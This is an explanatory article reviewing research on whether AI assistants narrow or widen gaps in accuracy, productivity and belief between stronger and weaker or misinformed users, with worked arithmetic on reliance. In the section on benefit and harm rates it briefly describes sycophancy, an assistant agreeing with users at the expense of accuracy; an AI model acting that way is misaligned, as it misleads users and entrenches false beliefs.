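# Does AI assistance widen or narrow the gap between informed and misinformed users?

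## What counts as a gap between informed and misinformed users

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, that answer questions and help with tasks in ordinary language. Their users differ in how well they could do a task without help and in what they already know. Some know the right answer to their question, some have no idea, and some are sure of a wrong one. Economists, political scientists and media researchers have all asked whether AI assistance makes these users more alike or less alike, and their answers seem to conflict.

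Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, list earlier studies in which AI narrowed performance gaps and others in which it widened them. Among 5,172 customer-support agents, novices and less skilled agents resolved roughly 30 to 34% more issues per hour with an AI assistant, while the most experienced agents improved little. Among Kenyan entrepreneurs, AI business advice helped those who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly. In their own experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina, AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people on a business task.

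Some of this conflict is real, because tasks and users differ. But "gap" can also refer to different quantities: how well two groups perform a task, how many of their beliefs are true, how sure they are, and what they know once the assistant is gone. The results also depend on which groups are compared. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review of tools that look for broken bones on scans, found that trainees, emergency physicians and other non-specialists gained the most, which narrowed their gap with experts but did not close it. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that neither experience nor measured skill reliably predicted which of 140 radiologists gained from AI on chest X-rays. Both findings can be true, because a junior doctor and a bone-imaging specialist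 differ much more in skill than two radiologists do, and a pattern that is clear across the wider range may be too weak to detect within the narrower one.

### Informed, uninformed and misinformed

Research on public opinion long sorted citizens into those who knew the facts and those who did not. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) argued for three categories in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*. Informed people hold an accurate factual belief, uninformed people hold no belief, and misinformed people firmly hold a wrong belief. The same labels fit users of AI assistants if they are applied to each person one question at a time. An informed user is someone whose starting belief on a given question is accurate, and the same person may be misinformed on the next question.

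Uninformed people guess when they answer a survey, and their errors mostly cancel out in the total. Misinformed people often share the same error, which does not cancel out and can shift public opinion as a whole. They should also be harder to teach, since they have a belief to defend. Kuklinski and colleagues conceded that these differences do not matter for civics trivia, such as the mistaken belief that the US Supreme Court has 13 justices.

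Their main evidence was a telephone survey of Illinois residents about welfare. One group of about 300 took a multiple-choice quiz on six facts and rated their confidence in each answer. Between two-thirds and 90% got each item wrong, and on most items the people furthest from the truth were the most confident. Of those who correctly said that 7% of American families were on welfare, 47% were very or fairly confident, compared with 74% of those who said 25%. For the average annual payment, the figures were 54% and 77%. The share of the federal budget spent on welfare was an exception, with slightly more confidence among people who answered correctly. A second group was told the six correct facts, and their views on cutting welfare were no different from those of people who had been told nothing.

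A blunter correction did work in a small follow-up. Students estimated what share of the national budget went to welfare, then said what share should. The researchers then told half of them the true figure, which for most was lower than both of their numbers. In that half, the mistaken estimates no longer predicted views on welfare cuts. Kuklinski and colleagues concluded that misinformed people can take in a fact if it "hits them between the eyes", but they called the result suggestive. The two groups had only 34 and 32 students.

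It is unclear how firm such beliefs are. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2022) asked people the same factual questions twice, weeks or months apart. On political controversies with two possible answers, people who were wrong the first time gave their answer an average probability of 0.74. The second time, they gave that same answer 0.55, close to the 0.50 of a pure guess. For people who had been right, the average fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. Graham concludes that most confident wrong answers are "miseducated" guesses, which people work out on the spot from misleading clues. If an experimenter classifies users as misinformed from a single answer and then reports that an AI assistant corrected them, some of those users never firmly believed their wrong answer.

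Low skill is different from false belief. Baseline ability means how well a person does the task without AI. Someone with low baseline ability may have no view of the answer and accept any sensible help, while a misinformed person already has an answer and will weigh the assistant's against it. On a true-or-false question, people who guess get about half right, while people who share a false belief get almost none. Education does not reliably separate informed from misinformed people either. Lind and Boomgaarden (2019), in *What we do and don't know*, pooled studies published between 1966 and 2018 and found that more educated people know more, but only on topics that are not politically contested. So the finding that AI helps less educated adults write a better business email is weak evidence about what it would do for someone who is certain that vaccines cause autism.

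### The knowledge gap hypothesis

The worry that new information mostly helps people who already have plenty long predates AI. Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) gave it its standard form, the knowledge gap hypothesis, in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*. They proposed that as mass media bring more information into a society, people of higher socioeconomic status acquire it faster, so the gap in knowledge tends to grow. They used education as the measure of status. Less educated people also learn, but more slowly. The hypothesis applies mainly to science and public affairs, and they did not expect it to hold for subjects with their own audiences, such as sports or stock prices.

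They offered five reasons:

- More educated people read and understand such material better.
- They already know more, so they notice a new item and can make sense of it.
- They have wider circles of people with whom to discuss it.
- People seek out, accept and remember information selectively, in ways that vary with education and attitudes.
- Print carried most of this news. It catered to higher-status readers and tended to drop topics once they stopped being new.

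The clearest evidence came from US polls on whether people would reach the moon in the foreseeable future, usually within 20 years. Between 1949 and 1965, the share who thought so rose from under 20% to over 80% among the college-educated, but only to 38% among people with a grade-school education. A newspaper strike in 1959 allowed a test of whether the gap is smaller when people get less news. After a week without local papers, college-educated residents of one town outscored high-school-educated ones by 0.44 items on an 11-item current events quiz. In a nearby town where the paper still appeared, the difference was 1.08 items. Tichenor and colleagues treated the strike result as tentative because the towns differed in other ways and nobody had tested the residents before the strike.

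They thought gaps might close if heavy coverage lasted long enough for everyone to catch up, though the media usually move on first. They also thought television might be a "knowledge leveler" because its use depended less on education. Lind and Boomgaarden later concluded that television keeps knowledge gaps about the same, while print and especially online media appear to widen them.

Morisco (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, extends the hypothesis to systems that generate text. Morisco argues that because access to these systems is now widespread, the gap depends on how users evaluate answers rather than on who has access. More educated users will tend to question an answer and compare it with other sources, while less educated users will tend to accept it. The paper is conceptual and reports no data. It also leaves open whether accepting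 more answers would hurt less educated users, which depends on how often the assistant is right.

### Benefit and harm rates

Some simple arithmetic makes that dependence exact. It is this reference's own, and none of the studies cited here presents it in this form.

Suppose a group gets a share *p* of its questions right before any help. The harm rate *h* is the share of initially right answers that become wrong after AI help. The benefit rate *b* is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. Then

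accuracy after help = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

The accuracy gap is the difference between two groups in the share of questions they get right. If a group gets a share *a* right without AI help, and the help turns a fraction *h* of its right answers wrong and corrects a fraction *b* of its wrong ones, its new share is *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*b*. When both groups have the same *h* and *b*, the help multiplies the original gap by (1 − *h* − *b*). That factor lies between −1 and 1 (below zero, the groups swap places), so the gap can widen only if the rates differ between groups.

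If two groups start at 80% and 40%, with *b* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.1 for both, they end at 82% and 66%, and the gap falls from 40 points to 16. If the second group instead has *b* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.3, as might happen when its members dismiss good corrections and accept bad ones, it drops to 34% and the gap grows to 48 points. The moon polls fit the second pattern. If we ignore anyone who gave up the belief, the benefit rate over those 16 years was above 0.75 for the college-educated and at most 0.38 for the grade-school-educated.

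The rates *h* and *b* depend on the adviser and on reliance, meaning how often a person follows the AI's advice when it differs from their own view. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the adviser is right with probability *q* whatever the user thinks, and the user's reliance is *t*. A user who starts out right meets contrary advice only when the adviser is wrong, so *h* = *t*(1 − *q*). A user who starts out wrong meets it only when the adviser is right, so *b* = *tq*. Since *h* + *b* = *t*, the gap is multiplied by (1 − *t*) whatever the value of *q*. Accuracy after help is (1 − *t*)*p* + *tq*, a weighted average of the user's own accuracy and the adviser's, so everyone's accuracy moves towards the adviser's, even when the adviser is bad.

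| Adviser right | Reliance, first group | Reliance, second group | First group (from 80%) | Second group (from 40%) | Gap (from 40 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 85% | 45% | 40 points |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 83% | 75% | 8 points |

The first two rows show why a narrower gap is not a reliable sign of good help, because the bad adviser narrows it by exactly as much as the good one, but does so by making everyone do worse. In the third row, the second group resists advice, as Kuklinski and colleagues would expect of misinformed people, and a very good adviser leaves the gap unchanged. If that group relied on the advice any less, the gap would widen.

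The fourth row bears on Morisco's argument. Here the weaker group accepts advice much more readily, and the gap nearly closes. If the stronger group took every right correction and refused every wrong one, it would reach 98%, and the gap would still be only 23 points. If the adviser were right only half the time, the same two groups would end at 90% and 47%, a gap of 43 points. On these assumptions, uncritical acceptance widens the gap only when the assistant is unreliable, so the conceptual argument cannot settle the question without data on accuracy.

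Measured reliance rates do differ between groups. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 283 people predict whether university students would drop out, see a suggestion from an AI adviser that was right 73% of the time, and choose again. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. Wrong advice misled people with experience of AI 32.3% of the time and people without it 40.2% of the time. But right advice also corrected the experienced users less often, 47.1% against 51.0%. With these figures as the rates of reliance on wrong and right advice, and a starting accuracy of 65.5% for both groups, the formula gives final accuracies of 71.7% for experienced users and 71.2% for the others. The gap is small because the experienced users lost nearly as much by rejecting right advice as they gained by rejecting wrong advice.

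In the model, the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the user's. In practice, some questions are hard for both, which lowers the benefit rate and weakens the narrowing. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, also weakens the narrowing. An assistant that always agreed would have *h* = *b* = 0 and leave the accuracy gap unchanged.

### Where measurements mislead

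A group that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points. In the first worked example, both groups had identical rates, yet one gained 2 points and the other 26, only because the second had more wrong answers to correct. This ceiling effect can be severe among experts. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed 227 radiologists whose accuracy averaged 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, so even a perfect assistant could have added less than ten points. A test can also be so easy with AI that everyone gets full marks, which hides real differences. Cruces and colleagues checked for this and found that scores with AI were still well spread out.

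Regression to the mean is harder to spot. Any single score mixes ability with luck. People who score worst on one occasion were, on average, unlucky, so they tend to do better next time with or without help. When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill and their gain from AI on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain more, with each extra point of unassisted error associated with about 0.36 points more improvement. When they used separate cases for the two measurements, the association was no longer statistically significant. Caplin and colleagues, whose earlier image-classification experiment Martin revisits, avoided the problem by measuring people's traits on one set of images and their results on another. Martin had fewer cases per person, and so left each patient out in turn when calculating the radiologist's ability.

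Sorting people by their beliefs can lead to the same mistake. Graham asked Americans which of four items the federal government spends least on (the answer is foreign aid), and asked them again one to three weeks later. The share who were right barely changed, from 28.4% to 29.1%, but only 65.1% of those who were right the first time were right again. The totals imply that about 15% of those who were wrong the first time were right the second time. These changes look like a harm rate of 35% and a benefit rate of about 15%, but the study had no adviser. Labelling people by their first answer would have shown the gap between the two groups shrinking from 100 points to about 50.

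This makes some results on chatbots hard to interpret. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), an experiment on correcting a chatbot's errors, people who had believed the false statement more strongly changed more after the correction (a correlation of 0.50). But a stronger belief has more room to fall, and extreme ratings drift back towards the middle even without a correction. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched to the AI's opposing position in 21.0% of cases but moved away from the AI's position in 19.3%, so not every switch towards an assistant is caused by it. This noise is sometimes small. Spillner and colleagues found that people abandoned a choice the AI had just endorsed in only 0.68% of cases. A comparison group that answers twice without AI would show how much answers change on their own.

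Whether the gap appears to widen or narrow can depend on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. Suppose informed users answer 80% of questions correctly and misinformed users answer 40%, and both groups gain ten points. The absolute gap is still 40 points. The relative gap narrows if measured by correct answers, where the ratio falls from 2 to 1.8, but widens if measured by errors, where the ratio rises from 3 (60% against 20%) to 5 (50% against 10%).

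The gap in confidence can also change when the gap in accuracy does not. On any single question, informed users are all right and misinformed users are all wrong, so the accuracy gap between them starts at 100 points and can only shrink. Anyone who says an assistant widens the gap on that question must therefore mean a gap in something else, usually confidence. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* reports that in 28.7% of cases, participants kept their position and held it more strongly after the AI confirmed it. Counting right answers would miss this change. It improves calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, for an underconfident user who is right, but worsens it for a user who is wrong.

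Finally, performance with AI differs from retained knowledge, which is what a user knows or can do after the assistant is taken away. In the Argentine experiment, more educated participants outscored less educated ones by 0.548 standard deviations (a unit based on the typical spread of scores) without AI and by 0.139 with it. Right after the task, Cruces and colleagues removed the assistant and asked everyone to explain the root cause of the business problem and recall details of the case. Among those who had used AI, the less educated trailed the more educated by 0.200, but they outscored similarly educated people who had worked alone by 0.171. They had kept some of the benefit, at least for the few minutes between the task and the questions.

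## Whether weaker performers gain more from AI help

Most of the evidence that AI narrows gaps comes from studies of work. Researchers give an AI assistant to some people but not others, then check whether people with low baseline ability improve more than people with high baseline ability. In the first large studies, people with low baseline ability improved more. Several later studies found the opposite, and the result seems to depend on what users had to do with the AI's output.

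### The early case for levelling

The best-known result comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which compared customer support workers who had an AI assistant with those still waiting to receive it. With the assistant, workers resolved 14% more issues per hour on average, and most of the improvement was among novices and low-skilled workers. The researchers suspected that the assistant spread the best workers' practices to everyone else, which would help newcomers a great deal and teach the best workers nothing, but they called their evidence for this suggestive. A later version of the paper put the average gain at 15% and reported that the most experienced workers became slightly faster. The gap in quality narrowed because weaker workers improved and the most experienced workers' quality fell slightly.

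Other early studies also found that weaker performers gained more from AI help, and Cruces and colleagues summarise the main ones. In a 2023 experiment, Noy and Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals a writing task and let some of them use ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised quality by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut completion time by about 0.83, and those whose initial writing was weakest gained most. In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, Cui and colleagues found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks completed by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers. In an experiment with 758 management consultants, weaker performers improved by about 43% and stronger ones by about 17% on tasks that suited the AI.

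Those are relative gains. The gap in points also narrowed, unless the stronger consultants had scored more than two and a half times as high as the weaker ones.

A 2025 experiment found the same pattern among students, who each wrote one essay with AI assistance and one without. Everyone benefited, but the weaker writers gained more, and there was no sign that the stronger writers used AI in more sophisticated ways. If the unaided essay served both to identify the weaker writers and to measure their gain, regression to the mean would explain some of the difference in gains.

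### Levelling across education levels

Firms tend to hire people of similar education for similar jobs, so a study inside one firm is poor evidence about the gap between people who left education after high school and people who went on. Cruces and colleagues ran their Argentine experiment outside firms for this reason. Their less educated group had a high school diploma and had completed less than half of a further qualification, if any, while their more educated group had completed more than half of one.

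Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss at a café, a food delivery service or a home appliance store. The email described a problem at the business, and an attached report gave the evidence in text, a figure and a table. Participants had to answer three diagnostic questions and propose a solution, for a reward of up to about $18. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report. Content counted for two-thirds of the score and writing for one-third. Scores below are in standard deviations above the average for less educated participants without the assistant.

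| Outcome | Less educated, alone | Less educated, with AI | More educated, alone | More educated, with AI | Gap alone | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0 | 1.24 | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Content | 0 | 1.17 | 0.53 | 1.30 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Writing | 0 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Found the root cause | 49.5% | 84.1% | 64.7% | 88.1% | 15.2 points | 4.0 points |
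| Minutes taken | 10.7 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Less educated people with AI scored far above more educated people without it. The gap closed about as much in content as in writing, so the assistant did more than polish prose. The gap that remained with AI was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although Cruces and colleagues consider it large enough to matter.

The figures for finding the root cause suggest why the gap narrowed. If the AI turned no right diagnosis wrong, it corrected about 69% of the less educated users who would otherwise have been wrong, and 66% of the more educated. The less educated gained more because more of them would have been wrong without it.

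Two features of the design could have distorted these results. About 13% of the people who were supposed to work alone probably used AI anyway, which would make the measured effect of the assistant too small. Also, an AI model graded the answers and might have favoured text by another AI. But two economics students graded a tenth of the answers by hand without knowing who had used AI, and their scores correlated above 0.9 with the model's. The estimated narrowing also hardly changed when a different model did the grading.

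AI can narrow a gap only if one exists. Cruces and colleagues cite unpublished work by Haslberger and colleagues on a representative sample of working-age people in the UK, whose performance without AI did not differ by education. In the Argentine experiment, everyone offered the assistant had it in front of them after a short tutorial, but outside experiments, people with more education and higher pay use AI more. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that surveys of actual use therefore give a different picture from the experiments. AI can narrow gaps among its users while the gap between users and non-users grows. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, adds that the experiments mostly cover workers whom AI helps and can reveal less about workers whom it replaces.

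### Where stronger performers gained more

The clearest contrary result comes from small businesses in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4 business assistant to a random subset of 640 entrepreneurs, then tracked revenues and profits. The version later published in *Management Science* found no detectable effect on average. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Regression to the mean cannot easily explain this, since it would have affected entrepreneurs with and without the assistant alike.

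The weaker and stronger entrepreneurs seem to have differed in which advice they put into practice. Otis and colleagues found no sign that the weaker ones asked worse questions or received worse answers.

A trial with student debaters had a similar result. In *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) randomly gave some students AI support to prepare for one-on-one debates. The trial lasted three days and involved 142 undergraduates in law, economics or business, according to Esade's *Can generative AI increase inequalities in the workplace?*. Roldán's research brief reports that highly skilled debaters benefited significantly more than less skilled ones. The AI could help students prepare, but they then had to answer opposing arguments that nobody could predict.

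Prather and colleagues (2024), in *The Widening Gap*, observed 21 novice programmers solving a problem with AI tools and tracked their eye movements. Twenty of them finished, so completion rates would show almost no gap. But the students who did well used AI to produce code they already had in mind, and ignored wrong or unhelpful suggestions. Those who struggled often followed such suggestions, became more confused, and overestimated their own performance. The study had only 21 students and no comparison group, so it is better evidence of how a gap can open than of how common such gaps are.

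The evidence is mixed on whether experienced programmers gain more from AI than less experienced ones. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, but Daniotti and colleagues (2026) examined data on more than 160,000 developers and found the gains concentrated among experienced ones. Cui and colleagues' field experiments controlled who received the tool, while the larger dataset covers far more people and everyday use, and neither advantage is enough to settle the question.

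In the management consultant experiment that produced one of the best-known levelling results, AI also made consultants less likely to get one task right. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, use "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks of seemingly similar difficulty that it does badly. The levelling result came from consultants who worked on a task inside the frontier, developing and marketing a new product. A separate group worked on a task outside it, a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews and that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. According to a summary of the research by Business Data Solutions, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5% of the consultants who worked on this case without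 AI reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

The averages do not show whether weaker or stronger consultants lost more, so this result is not evidence of a widening gap. It does show that people who can solve a problem may still fail to notice an AI's wrong answer. Most of these consultants would have found the right answer alone. For the averages to fall as far as they did, the AI must have misled at least 16% of the consultants who would have done so in one group and at least 29% in the other.

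The article appeared in a journal in March 2026, but Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) dates the working paper on the experiment to September 2023. Models have improved greatly since then, and a current one may well solve the case that GPT-4 got wrong. The particular task matters less now than how hard it is to tell from a fluent answer that the AI has made a mistake.

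### Usable output and advice that must be judged

Copying helps explain why levelling went so far in Argentina. According to the chat logs, about 67% of the people who used the assistant asked it to write the reply, and 64% of their final answers contained a complete copy of its text. Less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to copy in full. Morisco expected them to accept answers more readily, and here doing so helped them catch up because the AI's answer was usually good enough to send.

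Careful work added little to the score beyond what anyone could get by asking the assistant. Cruces and colleagues found that, among people who requested a lot of help, those who spent a long time on the task and those who spent little had statistically indistinguishable scores. More educated users did give the assistant more detailed guidance and organise their conversations better, which may account for the remaining gap.

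Differences in ability matter less when everyone can submit the AI's own work. But a shopkeeper who gets business advice from an AI still has to decide which suggestions suit the shop, carry them out and live with the results.

Suppose an assistant gives two shopkeepers the same ten suggestions. Six are good and would each raise profit by 2%, and four are bad and would each lower it by 3%. A shopkeeper who adopts five good ones and one bad one gains 7%, while one who adopts three of each loses 3%. The ten-point gap comes entirely from which suggestions they chose. Adopting all ten would leave profit unchanged, so the weaker shopkeeper would have done better by following every suggestion. These numbers are invented, but they show how the Kenyan result could arise even if shopkeepers asked the same questions and got the same advice.

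How well the task is defined matters for a related reason. The boss's email in Argentina contained specific questions, and the report held everything the AI needed to answer them. By contrast, an entrepreneur who asks how to increase sales is likely to leave out facts about the customers, the street or the cash in hand, partly because it takes business sense to know which facts matter. The assistant can then offer only a range of plausible ideas, and the user has to supply the missing knowledge when choosing among them.

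Discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, matters most when the AI is unreliable. Even a careless user would gain if every suggestion were good, but when some are harmful, the gain depends on recognising them. Weaker performers often lack the knowledge to do so, as the struggling programmers did. But general ability offers only partial protection, as the consultants' case shows.

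This account fits the studies reasonably well, though nobody has tested it directly. The experiments differ in the kind of output, but also in country, users, length and measure of success. A proper test would give the same people the same AI, vary only whether they could submit its answer unchanged, and check whether the gap narrowed in one case and widened in the other.

Better models should make more output usable without judgement, which on this account tends to narrow the gap between workers on a single task. The effect on a whole job is harder to predict. Cruces and colleagues cite a model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality can rise at one stage of AI progress and fall at another, depending partly on whether the same workers are good at different tasks. In a job that consists of writing reports and meeting clients, an AI might make everyone's reports equally good. If the best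 writers are also best with clients, they lose one of their two advantages, and the gap between workers shrinks. If they are worst with clients, their writing no longer offsets that weakness, and the gap can grow.

### When an AI agent acts for the user

An AI agent carries out a task for someone, such as holding a conversation or negotiating a price, instead of advising them on how to do it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites one study in which agents reduced differences between people and one in which they amplified them. One might expect agents to reduce differences more than assistants do, because the user no longer has to judge each step.

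*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or a voice AI. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI's interviews were more structured and consistent, and applicants who had one were 12% more likely to receive an offer. An earlier version (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) gives the underlying offer rates, 9.73% after an AI interview and 8.70% after a human one. The AI covered enough of the required topics, with a natural opening and close, in 42% of interviews, compared with 39% for humans. Recruiters gave fewer low scores and more medium ones after AI interviews, while the share of high scores stayed the same.

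The agent reduced variation between recruiters by taking over their interviews, not by making weak interviewers better. It also worked for the hiring firm, not the applicants. The study is therefore good evidence that an organisation can make its service more uniform, but only indirect evidence about what happens when each person has their own agent.

Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) tested that second situation in *Agentic Interactions*. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used car for them, once as buyer and once as seller. According to the study's slides, the car was a 2020 Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Everybody had the same goal of capturing as much of that money as possible, and could test their instructions as often as they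 liked before submitting them. Other participants negotiated with each other directly.

Outcomes varied at least as much in the agents' negotiations as in the human ones, and if anything more. They should have varied less if the agents had brought the same skill to every negotiation. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no access to them. Better models made little difference. The authors call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and see it as a possible new source of inequality.

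AI agents would not necessarily reproduce the old inequality on a larger scale. Some links between personal traits and results were the reverse of those in human negotiation, so a person who does badly face to face may do well through an agent, and a good haggler may write poor instructions. Outcomes could spread further apart even as some of the weakest negotiators move up. Older skills still have value, however. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) found that principles from human negotiation theory still applied in a competition where participants' prompts guided more than 180,000 negotiations between agents.

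Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) seems to contradict Imas and colleagues on the effects of both instructions and models. Sixty-nine Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. In two of the four runs, the researchers randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, when the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

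Participants in the car negotiation had to do more of the work than Anthropic's volunteers. They had to write a strategy that would serve in many situations, so the quality of their thinking could affect every bargain. Anthropic's volunteers gave an interview of under ten minutes, and the model had to work out most of the tactics itself. The more of the strategy the model supplies, the more differences between models should matter relative to differences between users. This reading is tentative because there were few volunteers and they all worked for an AI company.

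People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for people with the stronger model. Twenty-eight people had the weaker model in one mixed run and the stronger model in the other, and 11 of them preferred their results with the weaker one. A poor bargain may be harder to notice than bad advice, because a user can inspect the advice but may never see the better bargain.

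AI agents can also make people more alike without making anyone more capable. Columbia Business School describes research by Matz, Horton and Goethals on 110,000 choices by 1,000 social media users, in which relying on AI agents made people's decisions more similar. When a choice is a matter of taste, no one performs better or worse, so more similar choices don't mean that weaker performers have caught up.

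### Better work and truer beliefs

None of these experiments sorted people by whether they held a false belief about the task. The less educated participants in Argentina had probably never thought about the café's problem before the email arrived, so they began as uninformed rather than misinformed users. Half of those who worked alone missed the root cause, but they had formed their diagnosis minutes earlier and, unlike misinformed users, had no reason to defend it. They also stood to earn money by accepting a better one.

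The researchers also scored the work, not the worker's beliefs. Someone can paste a correct diagnosis into an email without believing it, or even reading it closely. When Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away, heavy users who had spent little time on the task explained the problem much worse than equally heavy users who had spent longer, although their emails had been just as good.

The Kenyan study is the closer comparison for misinformed users. The entrepreneurs had to choose which advice to follow, and they acted differently on similar advice. A misinformed user who reads a balanced answer can likewise keep the parts that fit an existing belief and discard the rest. Otis and colleagues did not measure beliefs, so their result only makes this plausible. But it is a reason to doubt that equal access to good answers would make people equally well informed.

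Evening out writing skill can even help to promote a false belief. Some people in the Illinois welfare survey thought that a quarter of American families were on welfare, when the true figure was 7%. Suppose one of them writes a letter to a newspaper that cites the wrong figure and demands cuts, and an AI assistant improves the grammar and structure but doesn't correct the figure. The letter may then be as well written as one by somebody who knows the facts, which would close the gap between the two writers as the writing experiments measured it.

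## Knowing when you are wrong, and when to take advice

Anyone who gets advice from an AI has to decide whether to trust it over their own judgement. The right choice depends on how reliable both the AI and the person are, and many people misjudge their own reliability. Several recent experiments suggest that this misjudgement affects who gains from AI help.

### How to measure calibration

Someone who says they are 70% sure of each of a hundred answers, and gets about 70 of them right, is well calibrated, because their confidence matches their accuracy. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, turned this idea into a score. Their questions had two possible answers, and they took a person's confidence to be the probability that the person gave to the likelier one, so it could never be below 50%. The score is the negative absolute gap between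 average confidence and accuracy:

calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|

A perfect score is 0. Suppose someone looks at photographs of four strangers and puts the chance that each is over 21 at 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%. The last figure means a 70% chance of being under 21, so average confidence is 75%. If three of the four judgements are right, accuracy is also 75% and the score is 0. If only two are right, the score is −0.25.

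Because the score is an average, a person with perfect calibration can still be misinformed about a particular question. Someone who is 70% sure of three right answers and 90% sure of one wrong answer also scores 0, even though they are most confident in the wrong answer.

A simple example shows why calibration matters for taking advice. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time on questions with two answers, and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. When the AI and the user disagree, the one with the higher accuracy is more likely to be right. A user who is right 60% of the time should therefore always follow the AI, and would then be right 75% of the time. If the same user believes they are right 85% of the time, they will keep their own answers and stay at 60%. An expert who is right 90% of the time but believes they are right only 70% of the time will defer to the AI and fall to 75%.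 But a user who is right 60% of the time and believes they are right 70% of the time loses nothing, because they will still follow the AI. In this example, misjudging your own accuracy does harm only if it leads you to trust the less accurate party.

### Guessing ages with an AI

Caplin and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2026) ran an experiment to test whether calibration affects how much people gain from AI. They showed 732 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. Half of the people in the photographs were 16 to 19 and the rest were 23 to 26. The researchers randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate on half of the photographs. They told these participants that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. It was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Nobody found out during the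 task whether their answers were right.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. As in many studies of work, people with low baseline ability gained more. But among people of equal ability, those with better calibration also gained more. An improvement of one standard deviation in calibration went with an extra 1.35 points, about a fifth of the average gain. The published estimates imply these gains for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait:

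| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| High ability | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

The people who gained most were bad at the task and knew it. They were unusual, because nearly 80% of participants were overconfident when they worked alone, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

Calibration did not predict accuracy among people who never had the AI, which suggests that the calibration score was not just picking up ability that the accuracy score had missed. When Caplin and colleagues corrected for measurement error, the estimated benefit of calibration rose to 1.84 points, though with more uncertainty.

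In an online appendix, Caplin and colleagues separated the photographs that the AI judged correctly, about three-quarters of them, from the rest. When the AI was right, it raised participants' accuracy from about 70% to 84%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. If the AI never pushed anyone away from its own answer, good advice corrected about 45% of wrong answers and bad advice overturned about 33% of right ones. Participants could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, perhaps because the AI's estimates showed how sure it was. But 68% of those with the AI would have done better if they had copied it.

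Overconfidence reduced the gain from good advice by 2.5 points per standard deviation. It may also have reduced the harm from bad advice by about 1.9 points, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on. Even if it is accurate, overconfidence hurt people more than it helped them, because the AI was right about three times as often as it was wrong.

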